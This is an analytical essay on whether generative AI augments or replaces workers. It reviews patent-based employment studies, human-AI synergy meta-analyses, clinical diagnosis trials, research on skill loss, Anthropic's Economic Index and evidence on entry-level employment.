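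London's taxi drivers are the clearest case of a tool replacing one group's skill while augmenting other people. The drivers have to pass a test on the city's streets, and most have studied three or four years for it. A phone now gives anyone the route. Taxi drivers' wages have fallen, but millions of people who could drive but couldn't navigate can now carry passengers. Agrawal and colleagues describe a smaller example, a British landscaper with poor literacy whose mentor set up an AI tool to turn his notes into polite emails to customers. The tool does a writer's work and helps the landscaper get jobs.

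Agrawal and colleagues successfully rebut the claim that automation always harms workers. But their argument depends on workers receiving the gains, and they concede that the technology's owners might take them. It also depends on automation stopping at the first task, which in their taxi example is choosing the route. If software also drives the car, the newcomers end up in the same position as the taxi drivers they undercut.

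Technologies that extend human powers can also harm people. As Agrawal and colleagues put it, "one person's substitute is another's complement". Computers and the internet did many things nobody could do unaided, but they mostly helped educated workers and left fewer jobs in the middle of the pay scale.

How automation affects workers depends on which tasks it takes over. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare American accounting clerks with inventory clerks, whose routine work computers automated between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problems that required training. Their numbers fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from about $13 to $18. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting and stocking. Their numbers rose from 538,000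 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from about $14.30 to $12.40. Which group computers augmented therefore depends on whether augmentation means higher pay or more jobs.

### The automation-augmentation paradox

Augmentation can also turn into automation. Raisch and Krakowski describe how experienced recruiters at the bank JP Morgan Chase worked with an AI system for a year to learn which facts about candidates predicted success in the job. They removed predictors that were biased or socially unacceptable. Once the criteria seemed reliable, the bank automated the assessment. At the fragrance company Symrise, master perfumers spent two years confirming, rejecting and refining combinations that a system had found in a database of 1.7 million fragrances. The company then let the system generate new formulas by itself.

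In both companies, the experts' corrections made automation possible. The corrections became part of the recorded judgement which, according to premise 1, makes a model competent. The better the experts did this part of their work, the less the company needed them for it.

Automation then created new work for people and machines to do together. Symrise's perfumers now tell the system what a client wants, choose among its formulas and adjust the doses with it, sometimes over hundreds of rounds. Automated criteria also go out of date. If a bank starts to need data scientists, its records of past bankers won't show what makes a good data scientist, and people have to work out the criteria with the machine again. That will be hard if the bank has dismissed everyone who knew how to assess a candidate. Raisch and Krakowski conclude that managers can't separate automation from augmentation, and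 they call the lasting tension between the two a paradox.

Work does cycle between augmentation and automation, but the two don't contradict each other once we specify the task and the date. JP Morgan Chase's recruiters worked with a machine to assess candidates for a year, then the machine took over the assessment, while people still made the final selection. It is less certain that the cycle will continue forever. Raisch and Krakowski expected it to last largely because the machines of 2021 could do only the task they had been trained for and couldn't use common sense to choose between options. A general-purpose model can take on neighbouring tasks as well, so automating one task doesn't necessarily leave a person working with the machine on the next.

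One of their reasons, that someone has to take responsibility for the outcome, doesn't depend on the machines' limits. It will keep a person in the process wherever the law or the company requires one, but it doesn't determine how many people are needed, since one manager could take responsibility for ten thousand assessments.

### New work and displaced work

Although augmentation and automation are closely entangled, the best historical evidence suggests that distinguishing them can still help predict employment. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) used the text of US patents to study American occupations from 1940 to 2018. It defines augmentation innovations as those that improve or diversify what an occupation produces, and automation innovations as those that substitute for the labour used to produce it.

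To distinguish augmentation from automation, the researchers compared each patent with two descriptions of every occupation. One was the census's list of job titles, which indicates what the occupation produces. The other was an official account of the tasks workers perform. A patented method of strengthening fingernails resembles the title "fingernail technician", so it counts as augmentation for that occupation. An automatic mail-processing machine resembles what mail handlers do, so it counts as automation for them.

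Autor and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent increase in an occupation's exposure to augmentation patents raised its employment growth by 0.36 per cent over a decade, while the same increase in exposure to automation patents lowered it by 0.42 per cent. Because innovation and employment can influence each other, they based these estimates on breakthrough patents from two decades earlier. They also found that augmentation led to new job titles but automation did not. They estimate that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 held kinds of jobs added to the census since 1940, such as mental-health counsellor and wind-turbine technician. This figure is approximate because the census doesn't report how many people hold each title. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18 per cent of workers between 2011 and 2023 held jobs introduced since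 1970.

Agrawal and colleagues call the division between augmentation and automation misleading, but these results contradict them less than they seem to. Autor and colleagues label a patent separately for each occupation it relates to. For example, a system for securing data augments computer scientists and automates work done by office machine operators. Occupations with many patents of one kind also tend to have many of the other, with a correlation of 0.74 after 1980. So the distinction does predict employment in an occupation, provided that patents are labeled by their relation to that occupation.

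The study stops before generative AI, and it tracks occupations rather than people. A displaced mail handler benefits from the growth in nail salons only if he can and wants to work in one. Automation also seems to have destroyed jobs faster after 1980 than before, without a matching increase in the number of jobs augmentation created. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too rough to confirm this.

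### Rejecting the choice

Kehler and colleagues write that seeing AI as a standalone technology that either augments or replaces human decisions "misrepresents its nature". They argue that human thought enters at every stage, through the documents in the training data, the raters' feedback and the way users frame a problem.

Kehler and colleagues are right about "standalone", but a model that learned from people can still replace them, as the one that ranked ten thousand cover letters would replace recruiters. They also don't really give up the distinction between augmenting people and replacing them. They prefer augmentation, since they want AI to amplify human creativity and keep people involved.

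The proposal to use generative AI as collective intelligence shows that asking whether AI augments or replaces a worker leaves out augmentation of a group. A system that lets several hundred people compare one another's ideas in an afternoon may do something no employee ever did, so it takes over nobody's task. It may also make the group more capable without making any single participant more capable. Such a system can still displace someone, as the Habermas Machine would if an organisation used it in place of its human mediators.

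### Output, ability and understanding

A person who works with AI may gain in three respects, and a gain in one doesn't guarantee the others. Engelbart's stated aim, which Tong quotes, already combined greater capability, better comprehension and solutions to problems. It helps to separate them as follows:

- Output is what the person produces with the tool.
- Ability is what she can do without it.
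- Understanding is her grasp of why a result is right, which lets her explain it, adapt it or notice that it is wrong.

A new driver with a phone may cross London as fast as a taxi driver who spent years learning the streets, in which case their output is equal. If the phone's battery dies, only the taxi driver can finish the trip. A third driver might have memorised one route to the station without learning how the streets connect. She has some ability, because she can drive that route unaided, but she lacks the understanding to find another way if a road is closed.

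People can also learn from using an AI tool. In a call-centre study that Agrawal and colleagues discuss, an AI system suggested what support staff should say to customers, and the less skilled staff improved most. There was some evidence that they were learning how their better colleagues would answer. If so, they should keep part of the improvement when the system is down.

Gains in output, ability and understanding each need a different measurement. Researchers can measure output by scoring the work that people produce with the tool. To measure ability, they have to take the tool away and compare the users with similar people who spent the same time practising without it. Comparing users only with their own earlier scores would credit the tool with whatever they would have learned anyway. Researchers can test understanding by asking for an explanation, changing the problem, or planting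 an error and seeing who finds it.

Losing an ability isn't always harmful. Few people regret that they can no longer do long division quickly. The loss matters more when a person's job is to check the machine's work. A careers adviser who approves letters written by a model has to notice when it has invented a qualification. If relying on the model makes her worse at this, she may still approve as many letters a day, but her approval is a less reliable sign that a letter is accurate.

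### A test for claims of augmentation

IBM's corporate principles, as Raisch and Krakowski quote them, state that the purpose of the company's AI is "to augment human intelligence". This is a legitimate statement of purpose, but if it were read as a claim about results, no observation could count against it. A testable claim would need to specify who gains and at what, how the gain is measured, what it is compared with, and over what period.

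Suppose the careers service reports that its model augments its advisers. In the table below, the middle column lists the facts that might support this claim, and the last column lists other reasonable choices that could reverse the conclusion.

| Question | What the service reports | What else one could ask about |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | The advisers who still work there | All 100 advisers who worked there before the model, or the applicants |
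| At what? | Revising cover letters | Helping people choose a career |
| Measured how? | Letters per day | Interviews won, advisers' pay, or errors they catch without the model |
| Compared with what? | The same advisers without the model | The model without the advisers |
| Over what period? | The first three months | Three years, by which time their corrections may have trained a replacement |

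Even if the service's claim is true as reported, it may not support premise 3, because that premise also depends on how well the model performs without the advisers.

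## What experiments show about people who work with AI

To test premise 3 on its own staff, the careers service would have to measure how well its advisers revise letters alone, how well the model revises them alone, and how well the two do together. Researchers distinguish synergy from human augmentation, in which the pair has to beat only the person alone. If H, A and P are the average scores of the person, the AI and the pair on the same task and measure, then

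augmentation: P > H

synergy: P > H and P > A

Augmentation is the much easier standard to meet. According to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a person can meet it by copying every answer from an AI that is more accurate than she is.

### The arithmetic of synergy

Suppose a model checks whether 100 job applicants meet the requirements and judges 90 correctly, while a recruiter working alone judges 80 correctly. The recruiter then makes the final decisions after seeing the model's answers. She corrects four of its ten errors but wrongly overrides six of its right answers, so together they get 90 + 4 − 6 = 88 right. Her employer would see a gain of eight if it compared this result only with her earlier one, but the model alone would have got two more right.

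The general formula is

P = a + c(1 − a) − wa

where a is the AI's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the person corrects, and w is the share of its right answers that she wrongly overrides. In the example, c is 40 per cent and w is 6.7 per cent, so the recruiter is six times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. She still lowers the score, because the model gives nine right answers for every wrong one. To beat a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, c has to be more than nine times w. For a model that is right 99 per cent of the time, it has to be more than 99 times w.

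The table keeps the recruiter's own accuracy at 80 and her two rates fixed, and changes only the model.

| AI alone | Errors she corrects | Right answers she overrides | Pair | The pair beats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 12 | 4.7 | 77.3 | The AI only |
| 80 | 8 | 5.3 | 82.7 | Both |
| 90 | 4 | 6 | 88 | The recruiter only |
| 99 | 0.4 | 6.6 | 92.8 | The recruiter only |

With these rates, there is synergy only while the model's accuracy is between 75 and about 86 per cent. A real recruiter would probably override a better model less often, which would limit the damage, but if she never overrides it she adds nothing. Even if she always knew whose answer to trust, she could add less as the model improved. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's and the model gets 90 of the 100 applications right, at least one of them is right on about 98, so she could add up to eight correct answers.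 If the model gets 99 right, she could add at most 0.8. To do better than that, the two would have to work out answers together that neither would have reached alone.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general result about yes-or-no decisions made by a person working with an AI. If the AI is the more accurate of the two, and the pair never changes an answer on which both agree, the pair is more accurate than either alone exactly when the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. The paper also examines seven sets of clinical data and finds this synergy in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and their overrides were not right more often than wrong, which the paper calls a "dominance trap". The gains from synergy were small, about 1.5 per cent in one study and 3 per cent in another.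 Five of the seven studies used simulated AI systems. The two with real systems both showed synergy, which is encouraging, but two studies are very few.

### Human-computer chess teams

After losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted "advanced chess", in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines. They used ordinary computers and finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the machines to look deeply into the right positions, and concluded that a good way of working with a computer could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer.

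People cited this tournament for years as evidence that a person with a machine would beat a machine alone. But chess programs kept improving, and a grandmaster who overrules a leading program today usually picks a worse move. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs, nearly all top-level games now end in draws. Adding a person to a chess program helped for perhaps fifteen years, about as long as Licklider guessed that the human-computer partnership he envisioned might last.

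Chess is an unusually hard case for the human partner because the program has all the relevant information from the board. A recruiter, by contrast, may have phoned an applicant and learned that a two-year gap in her work history was a training course. A model without this information can't make up for it by getting better at reading applications, so the recruiter can keep correcting that kind of mistake until the model is given access to the phone calls.

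### Two meta-analyses

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the best-known test of synergy, combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expresses each comparison as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a correction for small samples. On average, the experiments showed augmentation, because people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but not synergy, because they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

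The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The pair did better than either alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks on which an AI system was right 73 per cent of the time. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, and with the AI they reached 69 per cent, still below the AI's score. They identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI, more than either achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong.

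The kind of task mattered too. When people chose between fixed options, the pair did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pair did better on average (g = 0.19), but this estimate came from only 34 results and could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A possible reason is that creative work is easier to divide, so a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the machine.

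These averages predict poorly what will happen in a particular workplace. About 98 per cent of the variation in the synergy results came from differences between the experiments rather than chance in who took part. The search for studies ended in June 2023, and most of the systems were older programs that classify things, not language models. The meta-analysis also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI can do alone, where a partnership might be most valuable.

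The design of the experiments may have limited how well people worked with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the same literature and reports that most studies never told participants whether their answers were right. Studies that gave this feedback tended to show more synergy, especially when the AI also explained its answers. Explanations without feedback were associated with negative synergy. People may need to see an AI fail before they can recognise when it is likely to fail again, but only an experiment that varied the feedback directly could confirm that feedback caused the difference.

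In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). In 2024 the team had hoped that generative AI would make synergy easier to find, but on average it hasn't so far. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so more than nine-tenths of them can't be used to test premise 3, however large the gains they report.

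AI agents did nearly all the work of this second meta-analysis, from finding papers to extracting the figures. The three researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, and an audit of 30 papers by another company's model found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. The researchers consider their own checks too small to establish how reliable the process is.

### Doctors and language models

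Medicine has the clearest trials with language models because researchers can score the answers. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and a random half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had carefully refined, scored 92.

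One explanation was that physicians didn't know how to use a chatbot. *From Tool to Teammate* therefore tested a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate with them on diagnosis. This time the physicians improved but still didn't outperform the model.

In a newer trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) asked 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists, to name up to three possible diagnoses for complex cases. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise their answers. The table compares the three trials. Its figures are percentages, but each trial scored answers differently, so only figures in the same row can be compared.

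| Trial | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot | 74 | 76 | 92 |
| GPT-4 set up to collaborate | 75 | 82 or 85, depending on the workflow | 90 |
| GPT-5 in kidney disease | 37.2 | 57.5 | 77.1 |

The kidney trial also shows that most of the gap between the clinicians and the model came from correct suggestions that the clinicians did not accept. In 178 answers, the clinician began with a wrong diagnosis and GPT-5 suggested the right one. The clinician accepted the correction in 85 of these and did not in the other 93. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a mistaken suggestion. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a similar result for 227 radiologists, who gained nothing on average from an AI system because they gave its output too little weight.

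Other recent trials report augmentation. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* that physicians with the paper's model were 21 percentage points more accurate at diagnosing rare diseases than physicians with only an internet search. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians' accuracy was 65 per cent without AI and 75 per cent with it. For patients without access to a better diagnostician, gains of this size could matter more than whether a physician with AI outperforms the AI alone.

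The primary care trial simulated consultations, but most of the others use written cases, in which someone has already questioned the patient and decided what to include. That favours the model, because much of a doctor's work has already been done. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies in which language models beat people in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were realistic and the clinicians experienced. The 2024 meta-analysis gives more reason to expect synergy where doctors still outperform the model.

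The largest trial with real patients tested an AI system that reads breast-screening images. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reports that among nearly 106,000 Swedish women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. It also cut the reading workload by 44 per cent. The trial is evidence that AI can improve screening for patients while replacing some of the radiologists' work.

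### Where the pair may beat both

The strongest evidence for synergy with language models comes from people's conversations with them. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed how 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with a model. People alone answered 55.5 per cent of questions correctly and GPT-4o alone answered 71 per cent, while people working with GPT-4o scored higher than either. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 39 per cent alone but raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points.

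Unlike Vaccaro and colleagues, Riedl and Weidmann define synergy as the gain from the joint process that neither partner's own contribution can explain. Their strongest evidence is that people improved even on questions the model could not solve alone, where copying its answer wouldn't have helped. They ran the same analysis on an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and explanations but couldn't reply. In that experiment, people with advice did worse than people without it on every question the AI got wrong. Being able to ask follow-up questions may let people catch a bad step and still use the good ones.

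Some people were consistently better at working with the model, and this skill correlated only moderately with skill at working alone (0.34). It was higher among people whose prompts took account of what the model was likely to know, a habit that did not help them when they worked alone. Similarly, in Woolley's groups, members' skill at reading emotions predicted the group's success better than their intelligence did. The evidence about prompts is observational, and a clear prompt may get a better answer whether or not its writer was thinking about the model's knowledge. Both models also date from 2024, and models that check their own reasoning may already do some of what these people did for them.

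In a field experiment reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 776 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without a GPT-4 assistant. Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it, and pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth. This is a large gain on realistic work, but it is evidence of augmentation, which is easy to mistake for synergy. The experiment didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the employees improved on what the AI would have proposed. A manager could use the same result to argue for giving everyone an assistant or for assigning one person where there used to be two.

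People and models can also achieve synergy by dividing the work. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal from Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study of radiologists, to let the AI read the scans it is confident about and leave the rest to clinicians. In *AutoAnalysis*, dividing the work was associated with more synergy, though this finding was exploratory. A hospital that did this well could be more accurate than either its radiologists or its AI. But most scans would have only one reader, so people and the AI would not be thinking together. Such a system would support premise 3 but give little support to premise 2.

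Premise 3 is false as a general claim about synergy, on the present evidence. It holds for some tasks and some ways of working, most plausibly where the person is better at the task than the model, knows something the model doesn't, or can question its answers. The weaker claim that people do better with AI than without it has good support, and it is enough for anyone who has already decided that a person must do the job.

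### What people can still do without the AI

The recruiter's chance of catching an error depends partly on how well she can judge applications herself. If working with the model weakens that ability, c will fall and any synergy will shrink, even if the model never improves. Psychologists use the term cognitive offloading for handing part of a mental task to something outside the head. According to a summary by Margondai and colleagues, people who do this usually perform the immediate task better but later remember less of what they offloaded. Automation has had a related effect on airline pilots, who also supervise machines. Their manual flying skills remain largely intact, but they have become worse at keeping track of the situation and working out what has failed.

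The clearest trial on learning is reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025). Nearly a thousand Turkish secondary school students practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a tutoring version that gave hints, or no AI. During practice, the chatbot raised scores by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as them. By contrast, in a trial at Harvard by Kestin and colleagues, physics students learned about twice as much from an AI tutor as from an active class on the same material, although they were tested straight after the lesson.

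Adults can fail to learn in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster than those who coded by hand, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about the library, compared with 67 per cent for the hand-coders. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code. In *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (2025), Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues describe a similar division among students fixing faulty code. Those who already understood the problem asked specific questions and did well, while the others asked vague ones and followed unproductive suggestions from the AI. If this pattern is general, AI helps people less when they have more to learn.

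The evidence that people who work with AI lose skills they already have is weaker than the evidence that they fail to acquire new ones. The most discussed study followed 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, using a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Before their clinics introduced an AI system that points out suspicious spots, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, in examinations without the AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent. The doctors may have come to rely on the AI and searched less carefully without it.

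Margondai and colleagues set out the good reasons critics have given for doubting that the doctors lost skill. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have. The study did not report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which also affects detection. If the doctors had become worse at looking, one would expect the number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths to fall significantly too, but neither did. Differences between patients and clinics can also easily exceed the six-point drop. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, detection without AI was 20.3 per cent in one and 40.4 per cent in the other. The doctors may have lost skill, but a before-and-after comparison of this kind can't establish that.

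An even more widely reported study recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays with a language model, with a search engine, or unaided. Connectivity between brain regions was lowest in those who used the model. In the first session, 83 per cent of them could not accurately quote from the essay they had just produced. A published comment has since documented problems with the study's analysis and reporting. Even if the measurements are right, lower brain activity during an easier task is not evidence of damage. The failure to quote is more informative, because it suggests that many of these writers composed little of their essays themselves.

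### Accepting wrong answers

People who work with AI may do badly because they stop using skills they still have. Margondai and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Their accuracy was about 80 per cent when the suggestions were right and between 20 and 45 per cent when they were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Training may not be enough either, since Sánchez reports a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy.

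Better AI systems can make people less careful. In an experiment, recruiters given a high-quality AI read résumés less closely and performed worse than those given a deliberately lower-quality one. In a survey of 319 office workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI, the more they trusted the AI, the less critical thinking they reported. These self-reports can't show whether the trust was misplaced, and it is sensible to check a reliable tool less often than an unreliable one.

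These results seem to conflict with the kidney trial, where clinicians almost never gave up a right answer. One likely reason for the difference is that the clinicians had written down their own diagnosis before they saw the model's. But they also rejected about half of the model's good corrections, so asking people to commit to an answer first may protect them from the model's errors while making them miss some of its help. In the formula, this could raise both c and w. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right, since people lose more by rejecting a better model's corrections.

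Users can't easily tell which mistake they are making. In a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on software they knew well, AI tools from early 2025 made them 19 per cent slower, but they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown mainly matters as history. The misjudgement is more likely to persist and is a good reason not to accept users' own reports as evidence of augmentation.

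### Calculators and older adults

Research on earlier tools does not support the fear, as old as Plato's worry about writing, that new technology causes mental decline. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that students who used calculators improved at calculating and at solving problems. They also cite a synthesis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. The second finding is weaker evidence than it appears, because people whose minds are already failing tend to give up computers and phones, but it still counts against the idea that using technology generally wears the mind out.

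Neither body of evidence is about generative AI. Most older technologies stored or calculated things but left people to compose their own thoughts, just as a pupil with a calculator still has to decide whether to multiply or divide. A chatbot can also do the composing. Margondai and colleagues treat the claim that this makes generative AI more harmful than older technologies as a hypothesis with little support so far. Some of the best evidence for it comes from the Turkish trial, in which the ordinary chatbot would give students whole solutions and the tutor gave only hints. Students who used the tutor still had to work out the next step themselves, and their exam results did not suffer.

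## The objection that the framing understates automation

The main objection to the framing is that it mistakes a passing stage, in which people still add something to a model's work, for the nature of the technology. The Turkish students who used the tutor kept up because its designers had left them part of each problem to solve. An employer who needs a shortlist of job candidates has no such reason to leave part of the work to a recruiter.

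According to the objection, a person can add only what the model can't yet do as well or as cheaply. Developers keep improving models, so the person's contribution shrinks in one task after another. Once it reaches zero, premise 3 fails for that task, and the person in premise 2's joint system only watches the machine. In chess, for example, a claim made in 1998 that programs were by nature aids to grandmasters would have held for only about fifteen years.

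The objection is to the claim that generative AI augments people by its nature. It is consistent with premise 1, since a program can replace people by using what it learned from them, and with Licklider's view, since he expected his partnership to end. A high level of automation today would not prove the critic right, because the division of labour between people and AI could still be stable. The critic has to show that automation is increasing and give a reason to expect that to continue. A defender has to name a human contribution that doesn't shrink as models improve.

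### How people divide work with Claude

The fullest public record of how people and AI divide work comes from Anthropic, which develops the model Claude. For its Economic Index, Anthropic samples a million chat conversations at a time and has Claude assign each to one of five modes of interaction. Anthropic (2026) counts two modes as automation and three as augmentation. The table gives an example request from a job applicant for each mode.

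| Mode | Counted as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Write a cover letter for this job |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Write the letter, then make it less formal |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Help me rework my opening around these two ideas |
| Learning | Augmentation | Explain what recruiters look for in a letter |
| Validation | Augmentation | Tell me what is weak in my draft |

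Augmentation made up 56 per cent of chat conversations with Claude in January 2025 but only 47 per cent that August, when automation overtook it. By November augmentation was back at 52 per cent, with automation at 45, and the trade site PPC Land reports 53 per cent augmentation for February 2026. Among businesses that build Claude into their own software through a programming interface, automation made up about three-quarters of exchanges in November. In February, Anthropic (2026) found that automation in these exchanges had "decreased sharply".

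The fall in automation in business use may have little to do with how people work, so it may not count against the critic, who expects automation to rise. PPC Land attributes the fall to how the index classifies workflows. Programmers have been moving from chat to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which splits one job into many small calls through the programming interface. The index labels each call as a separate task, and each record is a single prompt and response with no link to earlier ones. A programmer who hands over a whole job can therefore generate dozens of records whose labels may not reflect how much she delegated.

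Counting conversations causes a similar problem in chat. Suppose a recruiter has nine discussions with Claude about how to word a difficult email, then gives it one instruction to write 400 rejection letters. Nine-tenths of her conversations count as augmentation, yet Claude wrote nearly all of her letters by itself. The categories also leave out anyone who isn't in the conversation. An applicant who spends an hour improving her letter with Claude counts as augmented, even if she would otherwise have paid a careers adviser for help.

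Automation in the index is also different from autonomy. Anthropic's example is a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated because the user does almost nothing, but leaves Claude few decisions to make. The overnight agent that chose the employers had far more autonomy, yet the index would count both as automation. Claude also classifies the conversations, which adds some noise because different versions of the model sort them slightly differently.

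By June 2026, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, and its report that month gave no overall split. The report compared people doing similar work in chat and in Claude Code. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. Claude had more autonomy in Claude Code for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and about two-thirds of the average difference came from people delegating more of the same tasks. The chat figures miss much of this move towards delegation. It partly reflects product design and not only a more capable model, because a gap remained when both products ran the same model.

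Two findings from the index favour the framing. People who had used Claude for at least six months iterated more and delegated less than newer users, and their conversations succeeded more often, by about four percentage points after Anthropic controlled for the task, model and country. Anthropic had expected experienced users to automate more. These users may be unusual, since people who found Claude useless had already left, but the result counts against the idea that users simply delegate more as they gain experience. Claude and its users also both did more in work conversations tied to better-paid occupations, where Claude wrote more per turn and users took about one and a half times as many turns.

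Usage can also lag behind what models can do. Anthropic estimates that language models could in theory perform 94 per cent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but TechInformed reports that Claude covered only 33 per cent in practice. Part of this gap arises because the measure of actual use gives more weight to automated uses at work. The rest of the gap means that automation could spread even if models stopped improving.

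### Young workers and customer service

Employers can automate work without dismissing anyone by leaving junior posts unfilled, so it makes sense to look for early effects among the youngest workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of American workers. After controlling for firm-wide changes, they found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 per cent in occupations exposed to AI relative to less exposed ones. Employment among experienced workers held steady. Employers had mostly adjusted the number of jobs rather than pay.

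The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mainly automates work. In occupations where it mainly augments people, entry-level employment grew robustly, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2026). This is the best evidence so far that the distinction matters for jobs with generative AI, as the patent study suggested it did for earlier technologies. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues took the distinction from the Anthropic Economic Index, so the problems with how the index counts also affect their comparison.

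Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the paper in August with data up to June. They found no widespread displacement across the economy. But employment of young workers in exposed occupations was now 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. If the less exposed group had grown from 100 to 110, for example, the exposed group would stand at about 89. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring, so the figure doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these young people lost their jobs.

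Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that models replace codified knowledge, the book-learning from formal education, more easily than tacit knowledge, the tricks people pick up through experience. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. This explanation fits premise 1, because codified knowledge is what people have written down. It also gives the critic a reason to expect the trend to continue, because experienced workers now record more of their tacit knowledge when they correct models.

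The gap may have other explanations, such as the sharp change in interest rates. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that rates affect employment in general but don't explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Their August revision concedes more, according to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article by 冷眸 (2026) on the Chinese site Huxiu. The gap shrinks once they account for education, and part of it appeared before generative AI was in wide use. It is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. The result also becomes more sensitive to the choice of statistical model once they control for each firm's overall hiring. They describe the relationship without making a firm claim about its cause.

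Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the effect in a national survey. Unemployment among recent American graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, or compared with older graduates and young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but aren't officially unemployed made no significant difference. Both results could be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and sells phones instead is missing from an exposed occupation but isn't unemployed, so the unemployment rate doesn't measure what she has lost. This explanation would also fit the July argument by Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Fortune (2026) contrasts his argument with repeated warnings from the company's chief executive.

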